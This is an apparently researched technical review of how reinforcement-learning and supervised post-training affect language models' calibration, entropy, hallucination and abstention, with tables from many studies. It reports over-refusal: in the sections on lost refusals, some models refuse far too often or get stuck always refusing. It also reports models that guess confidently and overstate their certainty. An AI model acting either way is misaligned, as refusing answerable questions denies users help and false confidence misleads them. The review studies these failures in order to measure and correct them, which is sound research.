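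Concentration can improve calibration on problems with several right answers. Suppose a model always solves a graph-colouring problem but uses six valid colourings equally often. Agreement is only 0.17 although accuracy is 100%, so the model looks badly underconfident. If training makes it use the same valid colouring every time, agreement rises to 1 and matches its accuracy.

When only one answer is right, the same fall in answer entropy can leave a model either well calibrated or overconfident. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and before training the more common one gets 60% of the samples and is right on 60% of the questions. The model's confidence, measured by agreement among samples, then matches its accuracy. Training raises the more common answer's share to 90%, which lowers answer entropy from 0.67 to 0.33 nats. The model is still calibrated if that answer is now right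 on 90% of the questions, but if it is still right on only 60%, confidence exceeds accuracy by 30 percentage points.

Average accuracy rises in both cases. Before training, 52% of individual samples are correct (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). After training, 82% are correct in the calibrated case and 58% in the overconfident one. The six-point gain in the overconfident case comes entirely from giving the same most common answers more often. Wu and colleagues observed higher accuracy per sample and lower answer entropy in all five models, but both changes can therefore occur while overconfidence grows. An engineer who already samples many responses per question can use the same data to tell the cases apart, by comparing the share of the most common answer with how often that answer is right.

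## Whether entropy and calibration move together when the training method changes

If entropy tracks overconfidence across training methods, then a method that improves calibration should also change entropy, and two methods that end at the same entropy should produce similarly calibrated models. Several researchers have compared training methods closely enough to test this, but most measured calibration and not entropy, so we have to infer part of the answer.

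### How dividing by the standard deviation produces overconfidence

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that a single division in GRPO's advantage formula can determine whether a model is calibrated. They trained models to state the probability of events whose outcomes are partly random. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. On average, this reward is highest when the stated probability is the true one, so the reward favored calibration under every algorithm they compared.

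In the synthetic version, they sorted 10,000 questions into 20 categories, gave each category a random true rate between 0 and 1, and drew yes-or-no outcomes at those rates. A stand-in for a language model chose one of 99 tokens, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. In the second version, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a given gene with the gene-editing tool CRISPR would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in cells. The outcomes came from real experiments, and the test used genes absent from training.

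They compared standard GRPO with a version that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. They also tested RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses, and PPO, which trains a second model to predict the reward.

| Algorithm | Synthetic ECE | Synthetic AUROC | CRISPR ECE | CRISPR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
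| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was nearly the same for all four, at 75% on the synthetic data and 67% or 68% on the CRISPR data, so it cannot explain the differences in ECE. In the synthetic test, the GRPO-trained model predicted 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. Tighter clipping and more updates per batch made no difference. The CRISPR figure for GRPO is somewhat unfavorable because the researchers deliberately used a late checkpoint to see where training led, even though validation reward had started to fall early in training.

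A group of two responses is enough to show the cause. Suppose the true rate is 0.7 and the model samples the predictions 0.70 and 0.80. If the event happens, the rewards are log 0.70 = −0.357 and log 0.80 = −0.223, so the reward for 0.80 is 0.067 above the group mean. If it doesn't happen, the rewards are log 0.30 = −1.204 and log 0.20 = −1.609, so the reward for 0.80 is 0.203 below the mean. Without the division, the average advantage of 0.80 is 0.7 × 0.067 − 0.3 × 0.203 = −0.014, so training correctly favours 0.70.

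In a group of two, the standard deviation equals each reward's distance from the mean. Dividing by it makes the advantage of predicting 0.80 equal to +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't. The event happens with probability 0.7, so the average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training now favours 0.80. By the same calculation, it favours 0.90 over 0.80 and 0.99 over 0.98, so the predictions rise until they reach the top of the scale.

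For large groups, Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximation. If p is the true rate and x the stated probability, then:

expected advantage of x ≈ p × (log x − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p) × (log(1 − x) − μ₀) / σ₀

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards when the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities when it doesn't. If the predictions cluster near 0.9, σ₀ is about nine times σ₁, because log(1 − x) changes nine times as fast as log x there. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the penalty for a confident miss nine times as much as the reward for a confident hit. This imbalance grows as the model becomes more overconfident. The researchers simulated groups of 1,000 predictions and found the bias with both logarithmic and squared-error rewards.

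This mechanism doesn't explain overconfidence under the usual binary reward. If a share q of the answers in the group are "yes", the rewards have a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)) whether "yes" or "no" is correct, so dividing by it scales the rewards equally in both cases. A binary reward favours certainty because always giving the likelier answer earns the most.

### Two policies with the same entropy

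Bereket and Leskovec compare calibration but not entropy, so the conclusion about entropy here is an inference. A policy that always writes "70%" and one that always writes "99%" both have zero entropy. If the event happens 70% of the time, the first policy is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident by 29 percentage points. The unbiased algorithms push the model towards the first policy, while standard GRPO pushes it towards the second. Splitting entropy by outcome or by position would not distinguish them, since every component would also be zero.

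High entropy doesn't guarantee calibration. A policy that writes "1%" half the time and "99%" the other half has an entropy of 0.69 nats even if neither number is close to the true rate.

Entropy might still have differed between the actual runs. When the true rate is 0.7, writing "71%" instead of "70%" lowers the expected reward by only 0.0002, so an unbiased algorithm barely favors one over the other. If the policy spread its probability evenly over the five numbers from 68% to 72%, entropy would be 1.61 nats. Standard GRPO rescales even tiny differences in reward, so it would probably concentrate probability faster. The overconfident run might then show lower entropy, but the extra entropy in the calibrated run would come from choosing between almost identical numbers, not from doubt about the event.

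### Supervised tuning compared with GRPO

Yaldiz and colleagues compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the correct option letter. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 CommonsenseQA questions and, separately, on 500 content moderation examples. Each table cell gives accuracy in percent, then ECE in percentage points, on CommonsenseQA.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
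|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 / 29.9 | 77.0 / 21.0 | 80.5 / 16.8 |
| Supervised | 68.6 / 7.4 | 79.1 / 8.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 |
| GRPO | 73.7 / 24.4 | 81.8 / 17.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 |
| GRPO with a separate loss on the answer letter | 73.7 / 16.0 | 79.2 / 12.9 | 82.4 / 10.6 |

Supervised tuning minimises log loss, which is lowest when the probabilities match how often each answer is right, so one would expect better calibration. But the models differ in more than their training objective. The supervised models answer immediately, while the GRPO models reason first, and confidence after a page of reasoning is a different quantity from confidence straight after the question.

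GRPO lowered ECE in the other models and datasets as it did in Qwen3-1.7B, by making answers more accurate rather than less confident. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, ECE fell by less than accuracy rose, and in the twelfth the two changes were almost equal. On CommonsenseQA, the sum of accuracy and ECE, which roughly equals the models' average confidence, was 97% to 98% before training and 98% to 99% after it.

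The models were already overconfident before GRPO began. When the researchers sampled 64 responses per question before this training, the answer letter had a probability above 0.99 in at least 94% of responses for every model and dataset. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in its samples, and these samples contained almost no cautious answers.

An experiment by Yaldiz and colleagues helps explain the extreme probabilities. They replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different option. The model switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases and again assigned its answer a probability close to 1. The model mostly copies the answer letter from the conclusion of the preceding text, so the letter's probability reflects how clearly the text supports an option rather than whether the option is right. Sampling several responses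 could still reveal uncertainty, because different lines of reasoning may reach different conclusions.

They did not report entropy, but these probabilities imply that it was already close to zero at the answer letter before training. When one of two options has a probability of 0.99, token entropy is only 0.06 nats, so it had almost no room to fall there. An alarm based on a fall in entropy would have had to respond to the reasoning tokens, and it could not have detected overconfidence that was present from the start.

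Their remedy also suggests that calibration can change without a visible change in policy entropy. GRPO trains every token except the answer letter, which has its own loss. This loss raises the chosen letter's probability after a correct response and moves the probabilities towards an even spread over the options after a wrong one. On Qwen3-1.7B, ECE fell from 24.4 to 16.0 points with no loss of accuracy, though the two larger models lost 2.7 and 1.4 points of accuracy. If the new loss raised entropy at the letter from zero to 0.69 nats in a 300-token response, the response's average entropy would rise by 0.002 nats.

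### Supervised tuning as a repair

Supervised tuning can also restore calibration after reinforcement learning. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose original training ended with GRPO. They trained separate copies on the same data with supervised tuning, with more GRPO, and with DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For multiple-choice questions, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other permitted labels. For open-ended questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table gives averages over seven tests.

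| Further training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised tuning lowered ECE by 12.9 percentage points and raised accuracy by 3.8, so most of the improvement came from the confidence values themselves. GRPO lowered ECE by 2.8 points and raised accuracy by 2.4, much as in Yaldiz and colleagues' experiment. The better-calibrated model was also easier to use in a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup from 1.6% to 83.5% with this model, but only from 25.0% to 30.6% with the original model, because most of the original model's confidence values were near 0 or 1.

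The training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests and included the question about whether an answer was correct, so the experiment doesn't show that the repair would carry over to other tasks. The source of the training solutions also affected accuracy. Tuning on the published solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, cut accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while tuning on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

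Xie and colleagues measured output probabilities but not policy entropy, which their repair could plausibly move in either direction. Training towards calibrated answers makes the final tokens less certain, which raises entropy. But the repair also trains on the model's own correct solutions, which makes wrong responses rarer, and wrong responses tend to have higher entropy. Average entropy might therefore fall while calibration improves.

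### Adding calibration to the reward

Engineers can also change what reinforcement learning rewards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to write an answer followed by a stated confidence q, using a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The reward is:

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². It is smallest when q equals p, where it comes to p(1 − p), which leaves an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² grows with p, the model earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and then stating its true chance of being right. With p at 0.7, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average and stating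 99% earns only 0.41.

Log loss would not work in place of the Brier score. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. Damani and colleagues show that a bounded penalty, such as the Brier score, can avoid this problem if its average is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true probability.

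One study trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack information. The study then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy (%) | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
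| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The results on the other question sets are good evidence that ordinary RLVR can increase overconfidence. Accuracy barely changed there, so the rise in ECE from 0.40 to 0.46 mostly reflects a change in confidence. In both settings, accuracy and ECE under the binary reward add up to almost exactly 1, and AUROC is 0.50, as they would be for a model that always states 100% confidence. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the trained model's answer tokens was just as badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but it still had an AUROC of 0.72. After training, the token probabilities therefore still held some information about whether an answer was correct, while the stated confidence held almost none.

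Most of RLCR's benefit came from the reward rather than the reasoning about uncertainty. Asking the model trained with the binary reward to analyse its uncertainty lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 even without that analysis. In a separate run on mathematics, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the binary reward, at nearly the same accuracy.

This comparison doesn't include entropy either, but we can infer from the reward formula that the best policy under RLCR can have zero entropy, as it can under a binary reward, because it can always give the same answer and the same confidence for a given question. Low entropy would then be compatible with an ECE of either 0.03 or 0.37.

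A calibration reward doesn't always work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports several attempts to train Qwen3-14B with a similar reward on trivia questions. In the longest run, which lasted 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. ECE ranged from 0.121 to 0.222, but only because accuracy changed. It was lowest when 81% of answers were right and highest when 69% were. Supervised tuning from the same starting point reached an ECE of 0.031. The runs were only lightly tuned, so they don't show that the reward cannot work on this model. One possible explanation is that the model rarely stated low confidence, so training had few cautious statements to reinforce, as with the answer letters in Qwen3.

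### Separating the reward for reasoning from the reward for confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict when a single reward combines them. Their proof applies to an overconfident model whose correct responses have higher confidence than its wrong ones. For such a model, the parameter change that raises accuracy fastest points partly in the opposite direction from the one that reduces calibration error fastest. Making correct responses more likely also makes confident responses more likely, which raises average confidence, although better calibration requires lowering it.

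The proof, however, holds accuracy fixed while confidence changes. Suppose half of a model's responses are correct, and its confidence is 0.95 in correct responses and 0.90 in wrong ones. Average confidence is then 0.925, which is 42.5 points above accuracy. If training raises accuracy to 60%, average confidence rises only to 0.93, and the gap shrinks to 33 points. Both of the theorem's assumptions hold in this example, yet higher accuracy improves calibration. The theorem does show a pressure towards higher confidence, but it doesn't prove that accuracy and calibration conflict overall.

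Their own method, DCPO, gives different rewards to different parts of the response. The reasoning and answer get the GRPO advantage for correctness. The confidence stated after them gets a separate advantage, based on its distance from a target that is a weighted average of the group's accuracy and the response's own correctness. With equal weights, if three of eight responses are correct, the target is 0.69 for a correct response and 0.19 for a wrong one. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests for Qwen3-8B. PCE stands for positive calibration error.

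| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy (%) | ECE | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Token probabilities | 49.0 | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4 | 0.248 | 0.362 |
| None | Stated | 46.4 | 0.435 | 0.426 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4 | 0.372 | 0.363 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5 | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8 | 0.128 | 0.126 |

Whether GRPO made this model more overconfident depends on the measure. With token probabilities, PCE and average confidence on AIME 2024 both rose. But accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 15 points, more than confidence did, and ECE fell. With stated confidence, PCE fell too.

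Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. Under the published formula, PCE cannot exceed ECE because it sums only some of the same terms, but for GRPO the reported PCE is 0.362 and the ECE is 0.248. The PCE calculation probably averaged over only the answers in overconfident bins. In that case, the gap grew among those answers while the error over all answers shrank. On AIME 2024, average confidence reached 0.98 and accuracy was 42.5%, which would make ECE at least 0.55. The reported ECE is 0.370, so the confidence and ECE figures must come from different responses or different measures of confidence. The ranking results are more consistent, with GRPO lowering AUROC from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence.

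DCPO's ECE is 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the untrained model's stated confidence and 0.372 for GRPO, and DCPO matches GRPO's best accuracy. RLCR is almost as well calibrated as DCPO but 4.3 points less accurate. Some of that gap may come from asking the model to state its confidence, which lowered the GRPO model's accuracy from 60.4% to 57.4%, only 0.9 points above RLCR. The best evidence for separate rewards is that when Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258.

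The DCPO paper measures confidence but discusses entropy only in theory. It argues that every optimal policy always writes the same response, which is false when several responses earn full reward. Still, DCPO comes close to holding entropy fixed while changing calibration. Its reasoning tokens get the same kind of advantage as in GRPO, and only the few tokens that state the confidence have a different reward. Average entropy over the whole response should therefore be similar under both methods, although ECE is about a third as large under DCPO. Comparing logged entropy curves from both runs would directly test whether entropy is similar.

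### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

Where confidence is informative within a response also differs between training methods. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three methods of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. Supervised tuning used correct solutions generated by a larger model, and reinforcement learning used GRPO with a binary reward. In on-policy distillation, the small model generated its own responses and the larger model provided target probabilities for each token.

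Their confidence measure is minus the average log-probability of the few most likely tokens. It rises as the next-token distribution becomes more peaked, so it is closely related to low token entropy, though the researchers leave entropy itself to future work. In the table, AUROC measures how well confidence before the first token predicts whether the model will solve the problem. The last two columns give accuracy when the answer is chosen by voting, first across all the model's samples and then across only the 10% with the highest average confidence.

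| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Vote of all samples (%) | Vote of most confident 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Supervised | 0.526 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

After GRPO, the model's confidence before reasoning tended to be higher on problems it later failed (AUROC 0.320). Confidence over a complete response was useful, though, and selecting the most confident samples raised accuracy by 5.4 points. Distillation had the opposite effect, with the best signal before reasoning and a harmful one afterwards.

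Changes in confidence over the course of a response help to explain these results. In the GRPO model, confidence on AIME 2024 problems started at similar levels for correct and incorrect responses, then became higher for correct ones. In the distilled model, confidence was higher for correct responses at first but higher for incorrect ones towards the end. The supervised model kept a fairly steady gap between the two, which made confidence useful for stopping bad responses early. Stopping its low-confidence responses reduced the number of tokens to 30% and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 18.8% to 26.9%.

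A peaked distribution late in a response is therefore a good sign after GRPO and a bad one after distillation, so applying the same rule for low entropy to both models would be wrong for one of them. The study measured how well confidence ranks responses and problems but did not measure ECE, so the GRPO model could still have been badly overconfident. The signal before reasoning was poor on the small AIME tests and also on the much larger MATH500, where AUROC was 0.255.

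Distillation can also distort stated confidence. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes student models that improve at the task but inherit their teacher's overconfidence, typically stating confidence near 1. Its proposed fix replaces the stated confidence in the training text with the student's own measured success rate, while still distilling the reasoning. As with DCPO, the correction applies to only a few tokens, and readers have to infer any effect on average entropy.

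### Experiments that measured entropy as well

A few experiments tracked both entropy and some property of confidence in the same run. Three of them measured confidence from token probabilities, and their results mostly support the view that the two move together. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) finds that GRPO raised accuracy but also made the model more confident in its wrong responses, which it links to entropy collapse. *CDE* (2025) tracked perplexity, which is low when a model gives its own text high probability. Early in ordinary GRPO training, correct responses had lower perplexity than wrong ones, but this difference gradually disappeared. Adding a bonus based on perplexity slowed the fall in entropy and preserved the difference throughout training.

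These results resemble those from Jin and colleagues' runs with different entropy coefficients and have the same weakness, since perplexity and policy entropy measure nearly the same thing. The lasting difference between correct and wrong responses is again the more informative part.

*SCARL* (Ke, Zhou and Wu, 2026) changes the advantage without adding a bonus. It compares the total log-probability of each response with that of the others in its group, and enlarges the updates for correct responses to which the model gave a relatively low probability and wrong ones to which it gave a relatively high probability. For example, if two correct responses have relative confidences of 0.4 and 0.1, their distances from the ideal value of 1 are 0.6 and 0.9. Dividing by the average distance of 0.75 gives weights of 0.8 and 1.2, so the less likely response gets the larger update. Every weight is positive,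 so no update changes direction. The weights also average 1 within the correct responses and within the wrong ones, which keeps the total advantage of each group unchanged.

In tests on Qwen3-4B-Base, adding the researchers' method to the DAPO algorithm kept policy entropy above that of every unmodified algorithm from step 12 onwards. The gap in confidence between correct and wrong responses also grew. The model solved 69.5% of test problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 67.1% for unmodified DAPO. Higher entropy and more informative confidence therefore occurred together when one part of the training method changed.

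However, this measure of separation can also improve for other reasons. A long response has a lower total log-probability than a short one, so the separation grows if wrong responses simply become longer. It also grows when responses of the same kind become more alike in confidence, which the method is designed to achieve. Ke and colleagues did not report ECE, and a model can separate right from wrong responses well while being far too confident in both.

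In a small experiment reported in *Thinking, Faithful and Stable*, Zou, Yao and Khalil (2025) found that entropy and ECE fell together, which we would not expect if falling entropy signalled overconfidence. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on 100 mathematics problems and tested it on 100 others. The reward favoured high stated confidence on right answers and low confidence on wrong ones, and it penalised sudden spikes in token entropy. Average entropy fell from 0.431 to 0.405, while ECE based on stated confidence fell from 0.42 to 0.19. Accuracy rose only from 34% to 37%, so it explains little of the change in ECE.

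The evidence for this result is weak. Only 52% of the untrained model's responses had the required format, compared with 96% after training, so the two ECE values may describe quite different sets of responses. The paper also reports an average distance of 0.38 between the untrained model's confidence and the correctness of its answers. ECE cannot exceed that distance when both are calculated on the same answers, so the starting value of 0.42 is doubtful. Even with a starting ECE of 0.38, calibration would have improved considerably, but entropy fell by only 6%. Because the reward acted directly on both entropy and stated confidence, the experiment shows that a training method can lower entropy and improve calibration together, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary training does so.

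## Whether entropy warns of hallucination and lost refusals

A well-calibrated model can still mislead people if it answers questions it should decline. Suppose it is right on 30% of a set of questions and gives every answer a confidence of 0.3. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it writes only the answers, 70% of what users read is false. A model can therefore decline too rarely without being overconfident, or be overconfident without declining too rarely. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Measured by agreement between its answers, the model's confidence was low, yet it answered every time.

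### Why a reward for correct answers favours guessing

Under the usual binary reward, "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. A guess that is right with probability p scores p on average, so guessing scores better than declining whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. For example, randomly guessing 1,000 people's birthdays, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right each time, scores about 2.7 points and produces about 997 false statements. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed use binary grading and give no credit for declining.

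GRPO's updates reflect this incentive. Suppose a model refuses in seven of eight responses and guesses correctly in the eighth. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331, so the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each refusal −0.38. If the guess is wrong, all eight rewards are zero and the group produces no update. A refusal's advantage is therefore never positive. As expected, *KARL* (2026) reports that binary rewards improved accuracy but eliminated abstention.

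Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Answering then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds t. The table compares this with declining, which always earns 0. (For a threshold of 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

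| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |

The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. On accuracy, o4-mini leads by two percentage points. But if each correct answer earns one point and each error loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

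This incentive doesn't depend on entropy. Suppose a model has ten equally plausible answers to a question. It scores 0.1 on average whether it always gives the same answer, with zero answer entropy, or picks among all ten at random, with an entropy of 2.30 nats. A model that always declines with the same response also has zero entropy. Training that replaces refusals with guesses can therefore raise entropy, lower it or leave it unchanged.

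Some hallucinations also arise before reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on a base model's error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. A model could avoid these errors by declining such questions, but better calibration would not remove them.

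### Refusals lost in training

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measures how training on answerable problems affects refusals. The researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition mathematics problems to make them unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary condition or making it vague. One problem concerned subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015, and the rewritten version refers only to "some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked 300 samples and judged 87% of the rewrites unanswerable. The test set contains 246 rewritten problems that people verified.

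They trained four models with PPO, and every problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Refusal rates on unanswerable questions fell in all four, by more than 80% in some cases, but the rates were already low before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems in the UMWP dataset before training and 8% afterwards.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned a reward. Each cell below shows the result of ordinary training, then the result with this mixture. SelfAware contains factual questions without known answers.

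| Model | Refusals, UMWP (%) | Refusals, SelfAware (%) | Refusals, rewritten problems (%) | Accuracy, MATH-500 (%) | Accuracy, AMC 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 | 70 → 70 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 | 72 → 72 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 | 43 → 40 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 | 70 → 70 | 57 → 47 |

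The mixture restored refusals in the three larger models with a modest loss of accuracy. The smallest model needed 30% unanswerable problems before it declined most of them. Shi and colleagues take the gains on SelfAware as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. That conclusion is premature, because they did not test the models on answerable factual questions. A model that declined nearly every factual question would also score 99%.

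Training can make models refuse too often. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) added unanswerable questions to the training of models that search for information. Depending on the starting point, the models either refused far too often, in one case 52.2% of the time, or kept answering the unanswerable questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for declining medical multiple-choice questions. Granite-3.3-2B never declined when the reward was −0.5 and always declined when it was 0.3. At 0.3, Qwen-3-4B declined 41% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. On open-ended questions, the method failed because the model said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

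*KARL* explains how a model can get stuck refusing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, and of eight responses to a hard question, five are wrong and three are refusals. The refusals get an advantage of +1.29 and the wrong answers −0.77, so training favours refusing before the model has found a correct answer, and learning stops once all eight responses are refusals.

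Shi and colleagues' main results include refusal rates and accuracy but not entropy, so we can only infer what an entropy curve would have shown. In the ordinary runs, the training batches contained no unanswerable problems, so the curve could not have reflected the model's behaviour on them. Even with such problems in the batch, the change would have been tiny. If a model declines a problem with probability 0.30 before training and 0.08 afterwards, the entropy of the choice between declining and answering falls from 0.61 to 0.28 nats. Averaged over a 500-token response, this drop is less than 0.001 nats per token. The choice also has zero entropy both for a model that always answers and for one that always refuses, so an engineer could not tell from a low value which failure had occurred.

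### More attempts with better calibration

Refusals can disappear even while calibration improves. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, that some reported gains from RLVR come from models attempting more questions. They counted the factual questions each model left unanswered, then compared accuracy and ECE on questions that all the models in a family attempted.

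| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions (%) | ECE on shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5 | 0.598 |
| 14B, supervised reasoning training | 102 | 10.5 | 0.692 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4 | 0.591 |
| 32B, supervised reasoning training | 76 | 17.5 | 0.640 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1 | 0.600 |
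| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6 | 0.317 |

DeepSeek-R1 answered 399 more questions than DeepSeek-V3, yet its ECE was much lower on the questions both models answered. That comparison excludes the questions that only R1 attempted, on which its accuracy was modest. An engineer who checked calibration only on the shared questions would have seen an improvement and missed the loss of refusals.

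In the Qwen rows, supervised training on reasoning text alone cut the number of unattempted questions by more than 90% at both sizes, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause. Monitoring entropy from the start of reinforcement learning could not have detected this loss, because it had already happened. Tu and colleagues recommend tracking abstention and ECE as well as output entropy, which would reveal such a loss directly.

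### Does exploration cause hallucination?

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) propose that entropy plays a more direct role in hallucination. They argue that reinforcement learning with a binary reward causes hallucination by making gradients unstable, by requiring randomness for exploration, and by letting the model settle on a wrong answer.

Li and Ng's argument about gradients starts from a model that rarely answers correctly. Most samples then give no learning signal, and the occasional correct answer gives a large one. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the variance of the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p). This shrinks towards zero as p does, although Li and Ng call it extremely high when p is small. The noise relative to the average gradient does grow as p falls. It equals √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01. This calculation uses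 a plain policy gradient without GRPO's group comparison.

They infer from this noise that the policy has to keep its entropy high to find correct answers, and that the extra randomness produces more hallucinations. But training doesn't necessarily keep entropy high just because the policy needs to explore. Entropy usually collapses in ordinary GRPO runs, so this explanation fits best early in training or in runs with an entropy bonus.

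The third argument is sound. Training can't correct a model that always gives the same wrong answer, because a group with no correct answers doesn't change the model. *DEEPO* (2026) identifies the same problem in models that process images. Li and Ng's theory connects hallucination with high entropy through exploration and with low entropy through repeated errors. If both mechanisms operate, neither a rise nor a fall in entropy reliably indicates more hallucination. Tu and colleagues attribute to Li and Ng the hypothesis that entropy pressure encourages "determinacy under weak evidence", which matches the argument about repeated errors but reverses the one about exploration.

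Li and Ng measured hallucination, not these mechanisms. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 53.0% of DeepSeek-V3's answers were truthful, compared with 45.2% of R1's. Several other reasoning models in their comparison were trained on R1's text by supervised learning, so their higher hallucination rates cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Li and Ng also examined 200 questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps.

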